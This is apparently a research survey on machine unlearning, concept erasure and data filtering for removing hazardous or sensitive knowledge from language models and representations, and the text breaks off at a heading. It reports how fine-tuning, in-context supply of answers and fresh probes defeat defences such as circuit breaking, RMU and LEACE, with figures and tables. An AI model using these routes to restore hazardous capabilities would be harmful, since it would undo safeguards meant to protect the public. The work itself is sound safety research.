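ELM and RMU are about equally effective at making Zephyr forget, but Zephyr writes much more fluently after ELM. ELM makes Llama forget more than RMU does and reduces its general ability less. Llama writes more fluently after RMU, perhaps because RMU changed less about how the model handles the topic.

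ELM also changes how the model responds. The original model can already imitate a novice when given a prefix with that instruction, and it loses no knowledge by doing so. A model could therefore come close to ELM's target by learning to respond on these topics as if a similar instruction were always present.

### Erasing directions from the weights

Das and Roy's method, LOCUS, uses the geometry of concept erasure to remove capabilities. It pairs each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic.

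The method first looks for the parts of the network that contribute to hazardous answers. The researchers run a hazardous prompt and a harmless one, then copy one component's activations from one run into the other. If harmless activations make the hazardous answer less likely in the hazardous run, the component was needed to produce it. If hazardous activations make that answer more likely in the harmless run, the component helps produce it. In Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the top 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect.

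Within these components, LOCUS then subtracts the harmless activations from the hazardous ones and finds the few directions in which the pairs differ most. Eight directions covered about 76% of the variation. It removes any overlap with the directions that the model uses for other tasks and edits each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W\,(I - \lambda\, Q Q^{\top})$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the remaining directions and λ is a strength between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the component no longer responds to anything along those directions. Finally, LOCUS applies further forgetting updates to the same components, leaving out any part of an update that would affect the model's other abilities.

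On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the three WMDP subjects fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests. Gradient ascent lowered WMDP accuracy to a similar 39.8%, but the model kept only 87.4% of its general performance.

Das and Roy cite LEACE as a precedent for LOCUS, but LOCUS has no comparable guarantee. LEACE provably removes every linear trace of an attribute from the vectors used to fit it, whereas LOCUS estimates its directions from a sample and spares those that other tasks need. LOCUS also removes the difference between hazardous and harmless prompts, and a component that responds to both in the same way may still contain knowledge about either. Das and Roy found that LOCUS slowed the recovery of the capability, but that strong enough fine-tuning partly restored it.

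### The same outputs from different weights

The methods so far may fail to remove knowledge only because their targets are crude. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving a model an ideal target, the outputs of a model that had never seen the forbidden material.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean text, intending to remove its Korean. They trained a reference model of the same design on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were practically identical, so by any test of outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean.

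But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They repeated the copying with a new model that started from random weights, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division. In both experiments, two models had almost the same outputs, but only one still had the capability in its weights. So a better target for the outputs can't ensure removal as long as training starts from the old weights.

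The experiment also suggests a remedy. Training a new model to copy another's predictions is called *distillation*, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first suppress a capability with a standard method such as gradient difference or RMU, then distil the result into a model with random weights. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't acquire hazardous knowledge that remains in the old model's weights but no longer affects those outputs. The removal is only as thorough as the suppression, because the new model can also copy any hazardous answers that the old one still gives.

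Distilling from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets the extent of the damage, from none at 0 to the loss of all the old weights at 1. Distillation then repairs the abilities that the suppressed model shows, but not the hidden ones. More damage made relearning slower, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

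Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. On WMDP, with Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed relearning in every test but reduced the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little here, since the text they used for distillation was only 0.015% the size of the model's original training data.

### Filtering the training data

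If a developer removes hazardous documents before training, the model never learns from them. Triantafillou and colleagues write $S^{\text{full}}$ for the set of all examples that show the concept. A developer who filters the data is trying to remove this whole set, which would produce the reference model directly. How much filtering changes what the model knows depends on how thoroughly the filter finds the documents.

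*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) cite statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but note that none of the statements gives precise details of what the company removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran the most detailed public test of filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion tokens in an "annealing" phase with more instructional and specialised material.

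The filter can work in two stages. The first flags any document that contains two or more terms from a keyword list, which a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects of the WMDP biology questions. In the second, a small classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples checks the flagged documents and rejects only those it classifies as hazardous. Together the two stages used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model itself.

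The stronger version of the filter used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase. The weaker version did the same in the main phase, but in the annealing phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and so removed 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little.

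The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used WMDP questions, excluding those that other models could answer without seeing the question itself. In a second test, the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous subjects, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The table summarises how well the defences held up.

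| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | resists | fails | resists |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | fails | resists | resists |
| Fine-tuning, then answer supplied in the prompt | fails | fails | fails |

The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. One would expect this if filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights and circuit breaking only stops the model from using it.

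To test whether models could use knowledge supplied by the user, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Non-experts would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. This confirms Shumailov and colleagues' prediction that a model can use forbidden knowledge it was never taught. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, until fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking.

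The combined attack requires an attacker who has the weights, can fine-tune them and already has the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the information gains less from the model. They also admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think suitable text for fine-tuning may be harder to get than computing power. Their own attack used papers that Li and colleagues had collected, and nobody has measured how well an attacker would do with less suitable material.

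The models were also weak by the standards of their time. The researchers stopped training soon after the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and they didn't train any of the models to follow instructions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides some later evidence about scale. It describes filtering viral proteins out of the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made these models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and the decline was generally greater in the larger models.

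O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model falsehoods rather than just keep it ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the results to the annealing data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess the answers.

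Another addition to filtering has worked better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to bring this model to the level of an unfiltered one as to do the same with a model that had only been filtered. Filtering already removes most of the medical text, so the extra resistance presumably comes largely from weights that are hard to retrain on medicine rather than from deeper ignorance of it. Resistance to retraining could be just as useful as ignorance to a developer who publishes the weights.

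### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on labels, and accurate labels for billions of documents are expensive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Missing a hazardous document is more dangerous than flagging a harmless one, because larger models learn more from each example and might learn hazardous knowledge from even the small fraction that remains. Hazardous passages also occur in otherwise useful documents, which is one reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

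*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the model learn from the hazardous text but controls where in the network it stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues' improved version, *selective gradient masking*, reserves a small part of each layer for the hazardous subject and sorts the training data into three groups:

- Text that is clearly hazardous updates only the reserved weights.
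- Text that is clearly harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- Text of uncertain status updates all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer removes the hazardous knowledge from the model by setting the reserved weights that store it to zero.

Masking has its main advantage over filtering when hazardous text ends up in the uncertain group. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With filtering, the model learned much of the language from even a little unlabelled Spanish. With masking, the unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the reserved weights too. Once these weights specialise in Spanish, they contribute most to predicting it, so further Spanish text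 changes them more than the rest of the network. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, though the largest model in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, using an imperfect classifier for the labels. They then counted how many tokens of biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of one trained normally:

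| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking resisted relearning as well as the stricter filter did, and the model kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Training with masking needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

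*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core. The developer can then serve both ordinary users and approved virologists from one training run, by switching the module off for the first group and leaving it on for the second.

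Roland and colleagues measure how well a model still handles a forgotten topic by finding how much of its training an ordinary model needs to do equally well. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one forgotten topic, meaning it predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. A model trained on filtered data scored 0.65. Stories on different topics share most of their language, so a method can work and still leave a score well above zero. The researchers also trained models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened with size. But the researchers' relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the attack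 by O'Brien and colleagues.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea of removable knowledge to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. It aims to move hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove.

Developers can also give different users different access without removing any knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that keeps its hazardous knowledge but learns to refuse unless its answer begins with a special marker. The developer's servers can insert the marker for approved users, and a user who types it into a prompt still gets a refusal. This changes only how the model responds, and anyone who has the weights can insert the marker, so the method depends on the developer keeping control of the model. A developer who publishes a GRAM model, by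 contrast, can leave out the virology module.

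## Why neither goal implies the other

A model that knows nothing about gender can still be unfair, and a model that can't tell hazardous topics from harmless ones can still be unsafe. This is because invariance and ignorance involve different comparisons, even though erasing gender from CV vectors and filtering virology out of training data both leave a model with less information than it would otherwise have.

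### What varies and what stays fixed

A test of invariance keeps the weights fixed and varies the inputs. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, call this goal "feature unlearning". Their definition is demographic parity, written with mutual information. If $f$ is the trained model, $X$ a random applicant's CV and $Z$ the applicant's gender, the condition is

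$$I(f(X); Z) = 0$$

Xu and Strohmer also allow a small leak and convert it into a limit on how often someone can guess correctly. If half of the applicants are women and the output reveals at most 0.01 bits about gender, nobody can use it to guess an applicant's gender correctly more than about 56% of the time.

Ignorance depends instead on whether the weights would have come out differently if the fact had been different. Deeb and Roger's criterion for the WHO's founding date has this form, and Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, had already published a more general version. Suppose an attacker who holds the weights computes something from them, such as the model's confidence on a particular image. Let $g$ be that computation, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $K$ a fact that depends on the forget set, which Golatkar and colleagues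 treat as random. They proved that

$$I\big(g(U(\theta));\, K\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U(\theta) \mid D)\;\big\|\;P_{\text{ref}}(D_r)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. Here the two distributions are those of the weights of the unlearned model, which was trained on the whole dataset $D$, and the weights of a reference model trained only on the retain set $D_r$. If they match, no computation on the weights reveals anything about $K$. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) uses a closely related measure, the remaining mutual information between the weights and the forgotten data.

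Golatkar and colleagues add a qualification. Anyone can infer some things about a forgotten photograph of a face, such as that it probably shows two eyes, because the retained photographs imply them. Only information beyond that counts. The condition for ignorance is then

$$I(\theta; K \mid D_r) = 0$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the final weights and $K$ varies across the training sets that the developer might have had.

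These papers don't compare the two conditions, but exchanging $Z$ and $K$ shows how little they have in common. The WHO's founding date is the same for every input, and a constant has zero mutual information with anything, so every model satisfies the formula for invariance to the founding date, even one that always gives the date correctly. The next applicant's gender is independent of what happened in training, so the weights of every model satisfy the formula for ignorance of it, even if the model is extremely prejudiced.

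### A fair model that knows all about gender

Suppose the hiring company builds its scoring system on a language model that can recount the history of women's employment and identify which first names are usually women's. The company runs each CV through the model, erases gender from the resulting vector and scores what remains. If the erasure is complete, the scores don't depend on gender, but the language model's weights haven't changed. *LEACE* describes this as one advantage of concept erasure, which limits a model's use of a concept by editing inputs or hidden states, without fine-tuning or even inspecting the parameters. Without the eraser, the model answers questions about women's employment exactly as before. The system as a whole holds slightly more information about gender than it did, because the eraser's formula records how women's CVs differ from men's on average.

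Adversarial training does change the weights, but only to hide gender in the vectors for CVs, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to lose a historical fact. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly distinguish concept erasure from their own definition of unlearning. Even if some class of predictors is guaranteed not to find a concept in the representations, the weights may not match those of a model retrained without the concept.

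### An unfair model that never sees gender

The company could instead delete the gender field, names and pronouns from every CV before training, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*. Xu and Strohmer describe a recruiting model that kept favouring men even without explicit gender markers, because other features, such as attendance at an all-women college, correlated with gender.

A small example shows that such a model can be completely ignorant in the formal sense. Of 100 female and 100 male applicants, 40 women and no men went to a certain college. Past recruiters selected a fifth of the college's graduates and half of all other applicants. A model that reproduces these rates selects 38 women and 50 men, so its decisions depend on gender.

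Let $K$ be the fact that the college admits only women. The training data consist of CVs and decisions, with every mention of gender removed. If the college had admitted only men and the recruiters had made the same decisions, the data would have been identical, and the weights would have differed only because of randomness in training. The weights therefore contain no information about $K$ beyond what the data imply, so $I(\theta; K \mid D_r)$ is zero. The model puts women at a disadvantage without containing any information about which applicants are women.

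This kind of ignorance can even hinder invariance. An insurer that doesn't know its customers' race can't correct for the effect of race on the colour of their cars, and most methods for invariance also need to know the attribute. LEACE and adversarial training need it at least while being fitted to a sample. Xu and Strohmer's definition allows the model to receive the attribute as an input every time. They show that, for some objectives, the best fully independent result comes from moving each group's distribution onto a common one, the *barycenter*, which is as close as possible to all the groups on average.

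Suppose three women have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and three men have 3, 4 and 5. The barycenter averages the two lowest scores, the two middle ones and the two highest, which gives 2, 3 and 4. The woman who scored 3 moves up to 4, and the man who scored 3 moves down to 2. A procedure without access to gender would have to treat them alike. Xu and Strohmer also measure usefulness within each group. If qualification correlates with gender, an overall measure could rate the model higher for revealing gender.

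### Storing less in general

One published result does derive invariance from a limit on the information in the weights. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) measures how much information a network's weights hold about its training data by how far the weights can be disturbed before performance suffers. It shows, with some approximations, that when the weights hold less information, the network also effectively uses less information about each new input. It combines this with a theorem, which also appears in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), that a representation that keeps everything relevant to the task is insensitive to irrelevant variation if and only if it keeps as little else as possible. A network that stores very little about its training data therefore has to ignore irrelevant details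 of its inputs.

This helps neither the company nor the developer much, because the result concerns the total amount of information in the weights, and removing one protocol or one founding date would hardly change that total. Also, a detail counts as irrelevant, or a *nuisance*, only if it affects the input and has zero mutual information with the task label. In a pool where 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men are qualified, gender isn't a nuisance. A network that stores as little as possible may well keep it, since it takes little information to store and helps predict who is qualified.

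The bound supports inferences from the weights to the representations, but not the reverse. Achille and colleagues remark that a network's weights may still contain information about nuisances even if the network doesn't use that information.

### Treating the topic as an attribute

A good objection is that invariance could still serve as the single goal. Whether a text is on a hazardous topic does vary between inputs, so we could let $Z$ be the label "this text is on a hazardous topic" and require invariance to $Z$.

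Xu and Strohmer take a similar approach to data deletion. They let $Z$ indicate whether an input comes from the retained data alone or from a mixture that also includes the data to be removed, and they require that the model's outputs not reveal $Z$. An auditor can check this without a retrained model. Xu and Strohmer also prove that a model which meets the condition and does well on the retained data has nearly the same overall distribution of outputs as a retrained model, provided the retrained model itself behaves similarly on both sources.

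The overall distribution of a model's outputs doesn't show which answer belongs to which question. Suppose half the questions on a four-choice exam are hazardous, and the correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D among both the hazardous questions and the rest. A model that answers everything correctly chooses each letter a quarter of the time, whatever the topic. Its outputs therefore have zero mutual information with the topic label, even though it gets full marks on the hazardous questions.

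Letters are unusually uninformative outputs. If the model writes full answers, a laboratory protocol reveals the topic, so strict independence would keep the protocol out of the output, but it wouldn't remove the protocol from the weights. Golatkar and colleagues imagine a handwritten-digit classifier that has to forget the digit 9 and now answers with a random digit from 0 to 8 whenever it sees one. They point out that the classifier may still contain information about 9s and merely suppress it. If all digits are equally common and the classifier reads the others correctly, its outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 8 whether or not the image shows a 9, so they are independent of the label "this is a 9".

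A network that had never seen a 9 would probably mistake many 9s for 4s or 7s because of their shape, so its outputs would depend on the label. In this example, the ignorant model fails the invariance test, although the model that suppresses its knowledge passes it.

Erasing the topic label from the representation doesn't remove the facts either. It removes the distinction between hazardous and harmless texts, but not the distinctions among hazardous texts, such as which of two reagents a protocol uses. For a yes-or-no label, LEACE removes only one direction from the representation.

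The model may lose its means of recognising which requests to refuse while keeping the dangerous facts. If its decision to refuse is based only on a representation that is independent of the topic, then by the data processing inequality the decision is also independent of the topic, and the model refuses hazardous requests exactly as often as harmless ones.

Methods for producing ignorance aren't designed to hide the topic from the model. RMU probably even makes the topic easier to read from the activations, because it changes activations on hazardous text far more than on other text.

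Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide evidence that a model can lack the facts of a subject and still recognise it. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They excluded individual medical tokens from what the models learned to predict, rather than dropping whole documents. The largest models scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model would with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation.

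The researchers then tested the concern that a model needs knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. Models trained with token filtering generalised better from refusal training on medicine than an unfiltered model. A model can hardly learn to refuse medical questions in particular unless it can distinguish them from others, so these models were largely ignorant of medicine but not invariant to the topic. Part of the reason may be that in one version of the method, the model still processes the medical words and only skips the training on them, which Rathi and Radford note could let it form a useful representation of those words.

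### Toxic language

Toxicity is harder to classify. A developer who wants a model not to write abuse is trying to reduce a propensity, but two studies from 2025 found that keeping abusive text out of the training data can backfire.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abuse. They then tried to make the models less toxic by *steering*, which finds directions in the activations that separate toxic from harmless text and shifts the activations along them while the model writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

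| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. Even with weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its general prediction error hardly rose. On a second set of prompts, the strongly steered clean model did better than the weakly steered 4chan model. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models worse again. Two common kinds of fine-tuning also worked better on the 10% model than on the clean one, though for one of them the difference was small.

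Li, Chen and colleagues propose that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in directions shared with unrelated concepts, so steering disturbs those concepts too. In their tests, linear probes detected toxicity slightly but significantly better in the model trained on 4chan data. Steering depends on this linear signal, which LEACE would remove, so a developer who made the representation invariant to toxicity could no longer use steering.

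*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) graded web text for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. All the models then received safety training, followed by fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. After that, a model trained on the unselected text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while a model trained only on the safest grade complied with 43.8%. Adding harmful text that another model had rewritten to explain its context lowered this to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it further to 25.1%, and adding texts about why harmful behaviour is wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

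Maini and colleagues conclude that "Safety is not about censorship" and that the model trained only on safe text had never learned how to respond to harmful requests. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the safest grade of text also covers fewer subjects. This narrower coverage may partly explain the five extra percentage points.

O'Brien and colleagues think this conclusion holds only for propensities, so it would not make filtering out virology a mistake. Their own filtered models did resist long fine-tuning on hazardous biology. A model can be toxic, or try to comply with a harmful request, without any precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small part of its training data, which can be removed. It can presumably pick up rudeness from ordinary text such as novels and arguments about football. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that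 Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and they produced the unwanted behaviour when prompts contained a few examples of it.

O'Brien and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. Two results from 2026 fit it. After filtering, Rathi and Radford's medical models were easier to train to refuse, unlike the models in the toxicity studies. The second result comes from *No Safe Dose*, which studies image generators trained on safety-filtered data. Fine-tuning them on attractive images, all rated safe by four automated judges, raised the share of unsafe pictures in every condition. By contrast, fine-tuning the filtered language models on Wikipedia articles did not bring back hazardous biology. *No Safe Dose* suggests that fine-tuning makes pictures more realistic in general, which also makes more of them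 count as unsafe. If so, the image generators didn't need to relearn anything specific.

None of these studies compares filtering toxic text with filtering hazardous facts using the same dataset and tests, so differences in models, filters and attacks could explain some of the contrast. The line between propensity and knowledge isn't sharp either. Understanding a coded insult requires knowing exactly what the code means. Complying with a request for help making a weapon is a propensity, but giving useful help requires knowledge, and a model trained on filtered data might comply more often while giving worthless answers.

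Still, the toxicity studies count against treating invariance and ignorance as weaker and stronger versions of the same goal. A developer who wants a polite model may need it to know what abuse looks like and to represent abusive text differently from other text, in which case the model is neither ignorant of toxicity nor invariant to it.

### One patient's diagnosis

In privacy, both goals seem to apply at once. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict how long each appointment will take, and a patient doesn't want anyone to learn from the model that she has epilepsy. Xu and Strohmer suggest picturing the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute. Her diagnosis is the cell where her row meets the epilepsy column. It is a $K$ as a fact in her record and a $Z$ as something that varies between patients.

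If the clinic deletes the patient's row and retrains the model, the weights hold nothing about her beyond what the other records imply, and her deletion request is satisfied. But suppose that 10% of all patients have epilepsy, compared with 60% of those for whom the model predicts a long appointment. A receptionist who knows these figures and sees a long prediction for her can raise the estimated probability that she has epilepsy from 10% to 60%. Deleting her row barely affects this inference, because the model learned the pattern from other patients. By the standard of Golatkar and colleagues, the inference isn't a failure to forget, just as guessing that a face has two eyes isn't.

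Or the clinic could make the predictions independent of epilepsy. Then neither the receptionist nor anyone else who sees only the predictions learns anything about the patient's diagnosis from the length of her appointment. But her row in the training data may still have left a trace in the weights, and someone who obtains the weights might recover it.

| Measure | Could the weights reveal her record? | Could a prediction reveal her diagnosis? |
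|---|---|---|
| Delete her row and retrain | no, beyond what other records imply | yes |
| Make predictions independent of epilepsy | possibly | no |
| Both | no, beyond what other records imply | no |

So both goals apply, and the clinic has to pursue them separately. It can't always achieve both. If the model's purpose were to diagnose epilepsy, predictions independent of epilepsy would be useless. The clinic could still delete her record, but to protect her from the model's inferences about her, it would have to restrict who may run the model on her data and see the result.

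## Who the adversary is and what an attack shows

Invariance can fail without an adversary, because a classifier trained for an innocent purpose may pick up gender from the vectors. The threat to ignorance is usually a person who wants the removed knowledge. That person's access may range from a chat window to a full copy of the weights.

### A classifier that picks the attribute up again

Suppose the hiring company erases gender from its vectors and later trains a new scoring model on them. Nobody involved wants to know an applicant's gender, but if gender helps predict past hiring decisions, the model will learn to use any trace of it that remains. This happened when researchers refitted the profession classifier after LEACE, and about two thirds of the bias that LEACE had removed came back.

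In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied such traces in tweets. They trained small networks to predict whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. Neither task has an obvious link to the author's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that a guess at any of these attributes would be right half the time, and used dialect as a proxy for race. A separate classifier could still infer race from the sentiment network's vectors for 64.5% of tweets.

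They then made one group more common among the positive tweets and the other among the negative ones, just as women may be rare among the managers in a collection of CVs. The classifier now identified race correctly 73.5% of the time. The network's accuracy on sentiment also rose, from 67.4% to 79.5%, presumably because it had begun to use race to predict sentiment.

Elazar and Goldberg next added adversarial training. After 50 passes through the data, the built-in adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time, so race seemed to be gone from the vectors. They then froze the network and trained a fresh classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same vectors. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The table gives the fresh classifier's accuracy for each pair of task and attribute. The built-in adversary scored around 50%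 in every case.

| Task | Attribute | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Elazar and Goldberg found the gap surprising. Overfitting doesn't explain it, since fresh classifiers could also recover the attributes from the tweets used in training. One likely reason is that the adversary and the network train together, so the adversary may score at chance only because the network changes faster than it can adapt. Rare words also seem to contribute, because the network has too few examples of them to learn to remove the information they carry. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its task at all.

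The study's networks were small by today's standards, but its advice to ignore the built-in adversary's score and train a new attacker afterwards, preferably on new data, is still good.

### A recipient who knows the attribute for some people

Experiments by He and colleagues showed a similar gap, this time with a deliberate attacker. In their example, a hospital shares encoded chest X-rays but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube. One recipient is another hospital, which has the clinical records of its own patients in the collection. It trains a classifier on those patients' vectors and applies it to everyone else's, without needing the images or the eraser. To simulate this, the researchers fitted the eraser on one group of patients, trained the attacker on a second and tested it on a third.

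A linear probe found nothing in the data used to fit LEACE, but a neural network still did well on new images. In 2018, too, a fresh attacker succeeded after the check closest to the defence had suggested that the information was gone, but the cause was different. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary missed something that an identical classifier could find, whereas LEACE meets the guarantee in its theorem, which doesn't cover nonlinear models such as the neural network.

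A linear attacker can also succeed by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. To check that this wasn't just an effect of fitting LEACE on other patients, He et al. fitted it on the vectors the hospital would release. A linear attacker who knew the diagnoses still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups. With TC-LEACE, which works within each diagnosis, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483, about what guessing would give.

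Some defences help the attacker. Orthogonalization, an older method, subtracts from each vector the part that a regression on the attribute predicts. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised the neural network's score by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no defence. The method removes the overall difference between patients with and without a tube, most of whom also differ in diagnosis. When two patients have the same diagnosis, this removes too much, and the excess shows which one has the tube.

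The choice of attacker also matters. For vectors from BiomedCLIP, a medical image model, the researchers' automatic choice between a linear attacker and a neural network scored 0.648 within a diagnosis, while the neural network alone scored 0.731. A hospital that tried only the weaker attacker would have underestimated the risk to its patients.

### A different population

Both studies tested their attackers on new people from the same source. Invariance can fail if next year's applicants come from another country or profession, even when the model, the eraser and everyone's intentions stay the same.

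In the earlier example with four vectors, after LEACE, people with $Z = 1$ had a second entry of 3 or −3, equally often, and people with $Z = 0$ had 1 or −1, equally often. Both groups therefore averaged zero. Now suppose that in a new population 3 is three times as common as −3. The average for $Z = 1$ rises to 1.5 while the other stays at zero, so a linear score based on this entry favours people with $Z = 1$. The perfect eraser, which kept only the sign of the entry, has the same problem. Its output revealed nothing about $Z$ in the old population, but in the new one it is a plus for 75% of people with $Z = 1$ and 50% of people with $Z = 0$.

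Fitting the eraser on a larger sample doesn't solve this, because the sample still comes from the old population. It does reduce the error from estimating averages on a limited number of people, which He and colleagues show is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the sample size. Their X-rays all come from one hospital, so their experiments don't show how large the effect of a new population would be. The company would have to repeat its tests whenever its applicants change.

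Ignorance is more stable when the users change. New users may ask questions that bring out something the weights still hold, but their questions cannot add a missing protocol to the weights.

### What a recovered attribute proves

Training a probe requires labels, so somebody has to know the gender of at least some applicants. The labels also mustn't correlate with something else the probe can read from the vector. When Elazar and Goldberg unbalanced the data for the main task, they still trained and tested the probe on balanced data. Otherwise the probe could have guessed race from the sentiment in the vector, and its success would have been little evidence that the vector encoded race. Small samples can also mislead. He et al. had few patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, so they estimated what an attack would score by chance, and counted a score within a diagnosis as a leak only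 if it was clearly above 0.578.

A probe that passes these checks and predicts gender for new people shows that the representation is not invariant to gender. It doesn't show that the hiring scores are unfair, since the last stage of the model may not use that information. Elazar and Goldberg go a little beyond this evidence when they conclude from the leaks that classifiers "likely condition on" demographic attributes. The rise in sentiment accuracy on unbalanced data supports that conclusion better than the probe does.

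The opposite inference, from a representation that hides the attribute to fair decisions, can also fail. Elazar and Goldberg state that in their balanced setting, a representation from which nobody can predict the attribute guarantees both demographic parity and equalized odds. Demographic parity does follow, but balance is not enough to guarantee equalized odds. In an example adapted from He and colleagues, one coin flip decides whether an applicant is qualified, and a second, independent flip decides whether the applicant is a woman. The representation is 1 if the flips differ. By itself it reveals nothing about gender, but a company that hires everyone with a 1 hires all the qualified men, none of the qualified women and all the unqualified women.

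### Prompts and activations

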